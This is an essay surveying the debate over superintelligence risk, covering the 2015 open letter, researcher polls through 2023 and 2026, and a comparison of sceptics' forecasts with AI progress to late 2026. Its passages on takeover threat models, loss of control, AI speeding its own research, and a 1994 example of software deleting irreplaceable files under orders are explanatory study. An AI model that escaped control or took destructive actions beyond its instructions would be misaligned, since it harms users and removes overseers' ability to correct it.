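Alexander's quotations are mostly accurate. He quotes Popular Science correctly but stops just before its writer concedes that panic and caution differ only by degree. The Turing passage is genuine, but it comes from the 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, not the one Alexander names. His worst mistake is saying that 75% of researchers believe superintelligence will follow within thirty years of human-level AI. The typical researcher in that poll gave it a 75% chance, which doesn't mean that a quarter of researchers disagreed.

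One of Alexander's readers objected that people who expect AI to succeed are more likely to make a career of it, so their belief in superintelligence proves little. Alexander was willing to accept this objection from anyone who did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, since the two objections together would leave nobody to trust.

People who build AI systems have more authority on what those systems can do today than on what somebody will invent next. Russell liked to cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who ruled out extracting useful energy from atoms in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The case is hand-picked, and people forget the many times when experts rightly doubted an invention, but it shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about his own subject.

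### The open letter of January 2015

Better evidence about the field had appeared before either Popular Science or Naam wrote. In the first days of 2015, the Future of Life Institute circulated an open letter at a conference in Puerto Rico. Max Tegmark hoped it would give common ground to people who feared superintelligence and people like Etzioni of the Allen Institute, who thought the press was giving their field a bad name. By 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed. (CSER is the Cambridge centre that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell advised.)

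The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) calls for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories wrote that people could already pursue concrete research directions. The text's strongest word for the danger is "pitfalls", and it contains neither "superintelligence" nor "extinction". It gives no date for human-level AI and doesn't ask anybody to regulate AI or slow it down.

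A twelve-page document attached to the letter went further. It divided the work into four parts. Verification means checking that a system meets its design, and validity means that the design was the right one. Security means keeping attackers out, and control means being able to correct a system that was built badly. The document ended with a passage on losing control of superintelligences. But someone who read only the letter was agreeing to something that almost any engineer would accept.

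That helps to explain why the institute's list of its prominent signatories includes LeCun, Etzioni and Bengio, as well as Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, then the president and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society. The list includes all four researchers whom Popular Science contrasted with Gates. The founders of Vicarious had signed by 11 January, although the magazine reported later that month that their company was doing nothing about superintelligence. These facts are consistent, because a company can want reliable AI without working on superintelligence.

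Brooks, Ng and Zuckerberg are not on that list, although Zuckerberg's head of AI research is. The list names fewer than a hundred of the more than 8,000 signatories at the time, so the three men's absence doesn't prove that they refused to sign. When AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor counted nearly 7,000 signatories, including many of the society's fellows.

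Signing the letter was easy and its wording was mild, so a signature is weak evidence of what someone thought of Bostrom's argument. The signatures are relevant to Ng's argument, though, because LeCun and Etzioni had endorsed a statement that useful research could begin at once, a few weeks before Ng said he did not know how to work productively on the problem. Ng could have answered that he meant evil superintelligence, while the letter was about AI in general. Even so, their signatures show that a person could think superintelligence was remote and still support safety research. Musk's $10 million soon funded the first grants for that research.

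### Between alarm and dismissal

LeCun was often quoted as a sceptic, but in early 2015 he took some concerns about AI seriously, according to a commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* who summarised one of his talks. LeCun thought human-level AI was not near, but agreed with Musk that it would raise important issues once it was. He thought people should discuss the risk but not act yet, partly because the public already overestimated it.

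LeCun's best-known line is that such things are "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". Slate Star Codex presents this as his answer to questions about the singularity in general. But the interviewer for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had just asked him whether people would be downloading their consciousness into computers in 30 years, which is a much stranger idea than a very capable machine.

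"Not acting yet" also understates what LeCun was willing to do. In a statement quoted by Alexander, he said that even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising was worth thinking about, and that people should "design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". His model was the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which came before genetic engineering was widely used. He added that there was "quite a bit of time", since he expected AI to arrive gradually. His example supports more urgency than he showed, because in 1974 leading geneticists agreed to stop some of their own experiments until they had worked out safety rules.

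Etzioni's scepticism was sharper. He had a professional reason to speak up, because Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up Etzioni's institute partly to counter negative messages about AI, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. In his December 2014 essay *AI Won't Exterminate Us — it Will Empower Us*, Etzioni argued that people who tell frightening stories about AI confuse intelligence with autonomy when they assume that a clever computer will form its own goals. He compared this to expecting a calculator to start doing calculations for its own purposes.

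Etzioni was right that intelligence and autonomy are different. A chess program can play brilliantly without pursuing any goal outside the game. But people supply the goal of Bostrom's paperclip machine. In the LessWrong thread *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, one commenter added that a short loop of code is enough to turn a program that can solve any problem into an agent. The loop has the program find the best next step, carry it out, look at the result and repeat. Another commenter thought, also reasonably, that people worried about AI had never shown this rigorously enough to convince a doubter like Etzioni.

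Etzioni had worked on a small version of the problem twenty years earlier. In 1994, he and Daniel Weld wrote *The First Law of Robotics*, a paper about software that does harm while following orders. In one example, a user tells a program to free some disk space, and it deletes irreplaceable files. They proposed letting people mark some things as not to be disturbed and others as things the program must restore when it has finished. The program has no will or malice, so the example counts against the calculator comparison. Later, in an interview with Inverse, Etzioni accepted that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more.

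Dietterich and Horvitz made the most careful case for putting other concerns first. They published an early version, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2015 and a fuller one, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, that October in Communications of the ACM, a leading computing magazine. In the fuller version, they doubted that an intelligence explosion was possible, because it "runs counter to our current understandings" of computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If each extra item in a problem doubles the number of steps, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would rise steeply.

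This objection is better than most because it gives a reason why self-improvement might stall, but it doesn't show at what point. Human brains face the same limits, and both people and programs get around them by accepting answers that are good enough. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that nobody had studied the question formally and that machines designing themselves might still make "significant jumps".

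They wanted computer scientists to concentrate on five nearer dangers: programming errors, cyberattacks, machines that take instructions too literally, clumsy handovers of control between people and computers, and the effects of automation on jobs and inequality. They named the third danger after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In their example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour without regard for pedestrians. They thought the car should work out what the passenger meant and ask when it is unsure.

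Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that many stories about runaway superintelligence are variations on this theme. If so, part of Bostrom's problem was already on their list of urgent work, and the two camps disagreed less about what to study than about how bad the outcome could be. They also called for more study of whether superintelligence could lead to "even temporary losses of control", although they thought computer scientists might well judge the risk to be very small and distant.

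Horvitz had held this view for some time. In a January 2011 NPR interview, quoted by Slate Star Codex, he doubted that a virtual receptionist could ever lead to something that would take over the world, but he thought the stakes were high enough to justify effort even if the chance was small. In 2008 and 2009, about five years before Musk's remark about demons, he and Bart Selman led a panel on the long-term future of AI for AAAI, the field's own society, with McAllester in charge of the discussions on control.

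Hassabis, who thought Musk and Zuckerberg were both extreme, also belongs in this middle group. He and his co-founders had signed the 2015 letter, and they had sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that Google set up an ethics board for AI. Several well-known researchers thus held middle positions, but it is hard to tell from a few famous names how most researchers felt. IEEE Spectrum's interviewer told LeCun that researchers were "extremely dismissive" of the singularity in private and more temperate in public. Russell, by contrast, reported that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously.

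### Two polls and a quarrel

The poll behind the dates in Bostrom's book was small. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the four groups approached in 2012 and 2013: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended one on AGI, members of the Greek AI society, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Of 549 people, 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom had urged people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided, but those interested in the subject still seem to have been more likely to reply. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, 65% of the AGI group replied, against 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek society.

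The AGI group also expected human-level AI sooner. Its median date for an even chance of it was 2040, and the Greek society's was 2050. The ten-year difference is modest, and both dates are far earlier than Brooks's estimate of centuries.

Etzioni thought Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for a long record of important work. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

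That September Etzioni published the results under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows saw no threat in the foreseeable future.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that he had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the most worried people in the field as evidence that it was not worried. Bostrom would have fitted the same category. In their view, the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

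Dafoe and Russell were right about this, and the same poll counts against Brooks's view that the timescale alone was a reason to relax. But their own evidence was also thin. They wrote that more than half of the most cited authors who answered Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. Only 29 of those authors had replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. In his response, Etzioni said that time would tell and apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he didn't defend his reading of the numbers.

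### The larger surveys

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, has run the longest series of surveys. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reports the views of 355 machine-learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey. Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, each time writing to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares all three rounds.

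| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 355 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines could take over every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
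| Wanted society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

In 2016, when Ng was still comparing fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, the typical researcher put the chance of something like human extinction at 1 in 20. That is far higher than Ng or Brooks would have accepted, though the same researchers thought an extremely good outcome was four times as likely. In the 2023 survey, senior and junior researchers gave similar answers.

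On some points the respondents agreed with the sceptics. In 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about AI came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding the research. Others read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Although 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, on the whole they did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. This is close to what LeCun and Dietterich had said in 2015, and it gives some support to Ng, although he had doubted that the work would be productive at all.

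In the table, respondents put the date when machines can do every job about 70 years after the date when machines can do every task better than people. The two dates ought to be much closer, since machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They also found that the wording of the question can affect forecasts of human-level AI, perhaps as much as any fact about AI does. People who were given a list of years and asked for probabilities gave dates twice as distant as people who were given probabilities and asked for years.

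The answers about extinction have a similar flaw. When Grace's team asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment from future AI of any kind, 47% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. When they asked another group about the same disaster happening because people could not control AI, 51% did. The second disaster is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The difference could be due to chance, but the second figure should have been clearly lower.

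Dietterich declined to take the 2023 survey, which was sent to roughly 20,000 people. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that asking people for the probability of extinction in itself promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. A British team instead asked more than 4,000 researchers to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% named existential risk, which did not make the top ten.

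These findings are compatible, because somebody can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The British survey was larger than Grace's, but only 4% of the people it approached replied, as Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. All these pollsters had some stake in the outcome. Müller and Grace had both signed the 2015 letter, Grace as a researcher at MIRI, and Etzioni ran an institute with a mission to reassure people.

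The newest poll, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers nearer and smaller disasters. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. These results can't be compared with Grace's figures on extinction, because a bad financial crash would count as a catastrophe.

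### What such polls can show

A poll of AI researchers is good evidence about what AI researchers think, within limits set by the people who don't reply. AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses in 2023. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question about outcomes, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad one:

0.38 × 2,704 ≈ 1,030 people

These people make up about 6% of the researchers contacted if everyone who didn't reply was less worried, and about 91% if everyone who didn't reply was equally worried. Neither extreme is likely, and Grace's team found that most groups replied at similar rates. Whatever the others thought, a thousand researchers reported this level of worry, which is enough to refute the claim that only outsiders worried, at least by 2023. For 2015, the evidence is the much smaller poll by Müller and Bostrom, the letter, and Alexander's list.

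The polls can't show how large the risk is. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and doing so takes more than knowing how to train a network. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, while people with a proven record of forecasting other events gave 0.38%. The forecasters were better at prediction in general and the specialists knew more about AI, but the figures don't show which mattered more.

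Researchers' predictions about AI's abilities are easier to check than their predictions about its dangers, and recent ones have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, Live Science reported that month. The experts could still be right about danger, but this is a reason to distrust their reassuring forecasts as much as their alarming ones.

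### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The 2015 letter had not mentioned extinction. The new statement also contained no milder claim for signatories to endorse. The organisers said they wanted to make it easier for people to speak up.

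Hundreds of experts signed the statement, including more than 100 professors of AI. Among them were Russell, Hassabis, Selman and Horvitz, who had all signed the earlier letter, though Horvitz had put nearer dangers first in 2015. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too. It was now hard to call the worried people outsiders, so critics questioned their motives. Some suspected that companies liked the publicity or hoped for rules that would suit them. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that some of those warning about AI had put billions of dollars into building it.

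Bengio had changed his mind by the time he signed. In a 2016 interview with MIT Technology Review, he had complained of people who were "grossly overestimating the progress" in AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and LeCun, also signed.

Brooks, Ng, Zuckerberg and LeCun did not sign. LeCun had once asked for precautionary measures against even a remote chance of an uprising, but by 2023 he was calling existential fears "preposterous" and comparing them to an apocalyptic cult, according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. All three prize-winners had spent decades building the same technology, so experience of building AI does not explain why two of them now thought it might kill everyone and LeCun did not.

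## How far away was it?

Brooks, Ng and Zuckerberg had different reasons for not worrying, but all of them thought dangerous machines were a long way off. Twelve years is too short to test a forecast of centuries directly, but it is long enough to show whether the obstacles they pointed to were as large as they believed.

### The forecasts side by side

Brooks thought nobody needed to worry about malevolent AI for a few hundred years, and Ng spoke of hundreds or even thousands of years. Zuckerberg gave no date for superintelligence, but in April 2016 he told Facebook's investors that within five to ten years computers could be better than people at seeing, hearing and handling language. He added that this did not mean computers would be thinking or be better in general.

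| Forecaster | Event | Expected date | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2014 | Malevolent AI | Not for a few hundred years | Too early to tell |
| Brooks, 2014 | AI with the intentionality of a lizard | 2044, with spectacular luck | Nobody has agreed on a test |
| Ng, 2015 | AI that turns evil | In hundreds of years, perhaps thousands | Too early to tell |
| Zuckerberg, 2016 | Computers with better perception than people | 2021 to 2026 | Mostly right |
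| Bostrom, 2014 | A program that beats the world champion at Go | About 2024 | Happened by 2017 |

Zuckerberg's prediction about perception was mostly accurate. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, the best systems now match or beat people on long-running tests of image recognition and language understanding. There are odd gaps, though. The best model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

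Zuckerberg's caveat has held up less well. He treated thinking as something separate from perception that could wait, but deep learning produced a good deal of both within his ten years. In 2025 a Google system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

Bostrom's guess about Go shows that sceptics weren't the only ones who expected progress to be slow. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive, in March 2016, and beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, fourteen months later.

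### Translation, cats and what-ifs

Ng cited the poor state of machine translation as evidence that human-level AI needed "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He was right that new ideas were needed, and one came in June 2017, when a Google team published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper described the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, which the team built for translation and tested on English, German and French. A few months earlier, Ng had told his Stanford audience that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years. A translation system is not sentient, but the episode shows that people can know an idea is missing and still have little sense of how long it will take to find.

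Ng had also observed that people learn a language from a tiny fraction of the text that machines need. That is still true, but the difference was a smaller obstacle than he had supposed. The companies mostly made up for it with more text and more computing power, rather than by making their systems learn as people do. Brooks now puts the cost of training a new model in the billions of dollars.

Brooks's example was that a network in 2014 could label a picture of a cat without knowing that cats are more like dogs than salamanders. A chatbot in 2026 can explain the resemblance and work out what would follow if cats laid eggs. Brooks doubts that this amounts to knowledge. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he argues that a language model has learned which words are likely to come next, so it produces something that sounds like an answer. When he first used ChatGPT, to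 adapt an old program to a new Apple chip, it gave him detailed instructions to call system functions that had convincing names but did not exist.

He adds that coding assistants improved rapidly during 2025, so the anecdote describes an early product. It is still a fair warning about trusting fluent answers. But if a system answers new questions about cats correctly, we can no longer predict much about what it will fail to do from the claim that it does not "know" what a cat is.

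Brooks has conceded more. In 2014 he treated symbol grounding as a major obstacle that researchers had hardly begun to overcome. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he writes that language models became proficient without any of the experience of the world that everyone had thought they would need. He calls the change "head spinning for most researchers, including me".

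Brooks's 2014 list of missing abilities also included working out what follows from a piece of knowledge and what would follow if it were false. Mathematicians do both constantly. In a proof by contradiction, they suppose that a statement is false and derive consequences until they reach an absurdity. Machines have become very good at this. They are less good at explaining how they know something, which was also on the list. Brooks now predicts that useful language models will have to be able to show which data led to which output, and he says Google's Gemini has made a start by linking to its sources.

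### What AI could do by late 2026

Brooks warned in 2015 against inferring wide competence from one impressive performance, so broader measures matter more here than a gold medal in mathematics. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its staff give people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and time the people. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

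If that pace continued, models would soon manage tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours:

log₂(2,000 ÷ 27) ≈ 6.2 doublings, and 6.2 × 3.6 months ≈ 22 months

That would be the autumn of 2028. Brooks's example of the iPod, whose storage stopped doubling once people had enough, is a good reason not to treat this as a forecast. Another reason is that the 27 hours apply to tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that required judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

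These failures are evidence for the sceptics, since none of the models tested amounts to human-level AI. But the models failed at the daily work of a professional research group, whereas Brooks thought it would take spectacular luck for AI to have even the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years. Even a model that designs a useless evaluation is attempting a problem that no system of 2014 could have started.

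There are also signs that AI is speeding up its own development, as Bostrom's argument requires. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report these figures. On a rough reading, AI would then account for this much of Anthropic's progress:

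0.8 ÷ 2 = 40%

Anthropic would then fall just short of Bostrom's crossover, which needs more than half. The figures are hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

### Hands and houses

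Brooks's scepticism has held up much better in robotics. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks on a standard simulated test of handling objects, but at only 12% of household tasks. Brooks had ended his 2014 essay by predicting that robots would become abundant in homes, shops, farms and hospitals long before anyone built a machine that could outwit people, but progress has largely come in the opposite order.

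Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* describes a November 2026 test in which leading language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts over ten tasks. It succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none of them ended a laundry task with any items in the washing machine.

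Brooks thinks robots struggle to use their hands because much of the information in handling objects comes from touch and force, which video doesn't record. Companies that make humanoid robots hope to repeat the success of deep learning by training on huge numbers of videos of people using their hands. But learning worked for speech, he argues, partly because engineers knew how to prepare the data. Telephone companies had spent decades finding out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and speech-recognition systems start from that work.

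Some laboratories have people steer the robots instead, but the operators feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes a colleague, the roboticist Benjie Holson, who estimates that this method is accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is precise enough to fold a towel, but not to do up a button. Brooks concludes that it is "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (Brooks), he predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036.

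He has a financial stake, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money. Even so, this argument is better than the one he made in 2014. He names a missing ingredient, explains why more computing power won't supply it, and makes a prediction that could be proved wrong by a stated date. But he once made a similar argument about language, and researchers got around that problem without supplying what he said was missing. Speakers at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing agreed with him about the shortage of data but expected a shorter delay. They said AI for robots was at least five years behind language models, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026).

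Slow progress on robotic hands delays superintelligence only if a superintelligence needs hands. Brooks wrote in 2014 that a malevolent machine would need dexterous hands "and/or other tools", and a machine already has other tools if it can operate computers, send messages and pay people to do things.

### How Brooks marks his predictions

In January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. Few forecasters do this, and he deserves credit for it. Most of the predictions give only an earliest date. He predicted that an AI system with the continuing existence of a mouse, for which each day is not a repeat of the last, would come no earlier than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He did not expect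 to live to see a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does.

In January 2026 Brooks judged that the predictions had "held up pretty well" and had, if anything, been a little too optimistic. In July he published another review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), in which he declared several of them correct before their dates had come. Two of these were about robots that he had said would not be in use before 2028: those able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and those that carry a parcel from a van into a house. He wrote that nobody had reliably demonstrated even one of the tasks for the elderly or given a plausible demonstration of the delivery.

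Brooks's statement that nobody had shown anything plausible for delivery may have been out of date within five months. The Chinese news report *2026人形机器人与具身智能实景实训挑战赛开幕* (Wang, 2026) describes a robot contest in the city of Ma'anshan in which the fastest team delivered a parcel to a door on a housing estate in 2 minutes 19 seconds. Other robots worked for 24 hours without a break and fitted 489 back panels to televisions, or about one every three minutes. The figures come from the organisers, who say that robots in a factory event worked autonomously but don't say whether the delivery robots did. Brooks's prediction will probably still prove correct, because it was about robots in regular use.

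Brooks is less consistent in marking driverless taxis. According to Stanford HAI, Waymo, Google's sister company, was providing about 450,000 rides a week in five American cities, with off-site staff who could take over when necessary. Brooks argues that this is not the technology that companies promised, and he is right that the remote staff matter. They can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and Waymo also pays gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested human confirmation at dark signals that they blocked junctions.

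But he had predicted that no driverless taxi service would operate in 50 large American cities before 2028, and in July he agreed to count services like Waymo's. That put the prediction at little risk, since Waymo was planning for only ten cities in 2026. He had also predicted that no driverless taxi would take passengers between places they chose in a major city before 2032, even within a limited area. If Waymo counts, that prediction seems to have failed already, yet he still lists it as open. He might reply that Waymo does not really go wherever a passenger wants. In another essay he complains that one of its cars was supposed to take him home but dropped him somewhere else.

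The entry closest to the debate about superintelligence is one he scored as a success. He had predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He says this was the large language model and that he was lucky with the date. But large language models are deep-learning systems, and in the same review he describes them as the familiar networks with many more layers. Deep learning went much further than he had expected, without the field having to move past it as he had predicted.

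He graded himself more strictly on chatbots. He had predicted that an agent with long-term memory and varied conversation would be in use by 2025, and he judged this too optimistic because language models have no real memory of their own. But ChatGPT was by then saving notes about its users between conversations, so a lenient judge might have counted the prediction as correct.

A larger problem is that a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something arrives early, so a person who expects everything to be late will usually score well. The list also has no entry for mathematics, programming or scientific research, the subjects in which AI surprised people most. Brooks admits that he did not foresee the form of the next big thing in AI, or the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 total launches to 582 in eight years. Both grew faster than he expected, but neither lowered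 his score. His scorecard is good evidence that he can spot exaggerated promises about machines in the physical world, but it gives much less evidence of whether he can tell when something will come sooner than expected.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Lifland and colleagues, a small group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, have some of the shortest timelines. They try to predict when AI will become superhuman at AI research, which they define roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timeline, gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

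Shane Legg of DeepMind expects AGI almost as soon, and has said for years that there is about an even chance of it by 2028. Other informed people expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that AGI was still decades away. Ng also says it is decades away, and the typical researcher in Grace's 2023 survey gave a similar answer.

These people are forecasting different things, and several of them sell AI or have built a reputation on short timelines. Still, the disagreement is now mostly between a few years and a few decades.

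Brooks makes the best case for patience in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026). He argues that people confuse processes with very different speeds. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid demonstration, and sometimes much longer. The first mathematical model of a neuron dates from 1943, but neural networks took over image recognition only in 2012. Hype spreads within months. Software usually takes twenty years or more to reach general use, and hardware takes longer still. He watched a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987. A technology needs more than fifty years of wide use to reshape the world economy.

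A reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter. Brooks replied that everyone in his examples had also thought that "this time is different".

His history is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will change by 2028. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, which could be dangerous in one company's data centre long before most businesses had adopted it. And his ten to twenty years is how long human researchers take to develop ideas. If machines do a growing share of the research, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, that period might shrink.

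### Was "centuries" reasonable in 2014?

In his essay, Brooks supported a long timescale by citing the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, who thought people were decades or centuries from fully understanding the deep principles of the brain. That may well be true, but engineers built large language models without understanding the brain. Brooks needed an estimate of how long it would take somebody to build a dangerous machine by any method.

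One can test "centuries" against a forecaster who knows nothing about AI except its age. Researchers had been trying to build thinking machines since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2014 they had failed for 58 years. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule for such cases, which here gives:

Chance of success within n years = n ÷ (n + 59)

This comes to 25% within 20 years and 84% within 300. Laplace's rule is too generous for a hard problem, because it assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. If the forecaster assumes 1% instead, the 59 in the formula becomes 157, and the chances fall to 11% within 20 years and 66% within 300.

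These figures deserve little weight, since they ignore everything people knew about the technology. But they show how much more a person would need to know to rule out human-level AI in the next few centuries. Brooks knew in detail what robots could not do, but not how long it would take to find the missing ideas, and he said himself that the timescale was an open question. On the evidence of 2014, he could reasonably have said that human-level AI was probably more than twenty years away and that nobody knew how much more.

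Brooks could still be proved right, since superintelligence has not arrived and his forecast holds if nobody has built it by 2300. But the forecast has lost most of its support. Of the things he thought a malevolent machine would need, today's machines have a patchy but useful understanding of the world and of people, though only clumsy hands.

Anyone defending "centuries" now would have to name a barrier that will last that long. Judgement, memory and dexterity could each be a barrier for years, and perhaps for decades. Brooks no longer argues for more than that in his dated predictions, which stop at 2050.

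### A small chance of an early arrival

Even if Brooks was right that superintelligence was most likely centuries away, that alone would not have made it safe to ignore the next twenty years. One LessWrong commenter who agreed with most of his essay still would not dismiss "some kind of left-field breakthrough in the next 25 years". That leaves open how much weight such a possibility should have had in 2014.

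Take a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within 20 years, which is close to the cautious version of Laplace's rule. Suppose that an early arrival would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that research in the meantime could remove a tenth of that danger. The expected number of lives saved, among 8 billion people, is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 8,000,000,000 = 8 million

Employing a hundred researchers at $200,000 a year each would cost $400 million over the 20 years, or $50 for each life saved. Ng would object that early research might achieve nothing. If it had only a 1 in 100 chance of working, the cost would rise to $5,000 a life, about what the most efficient health charities spend to save one.

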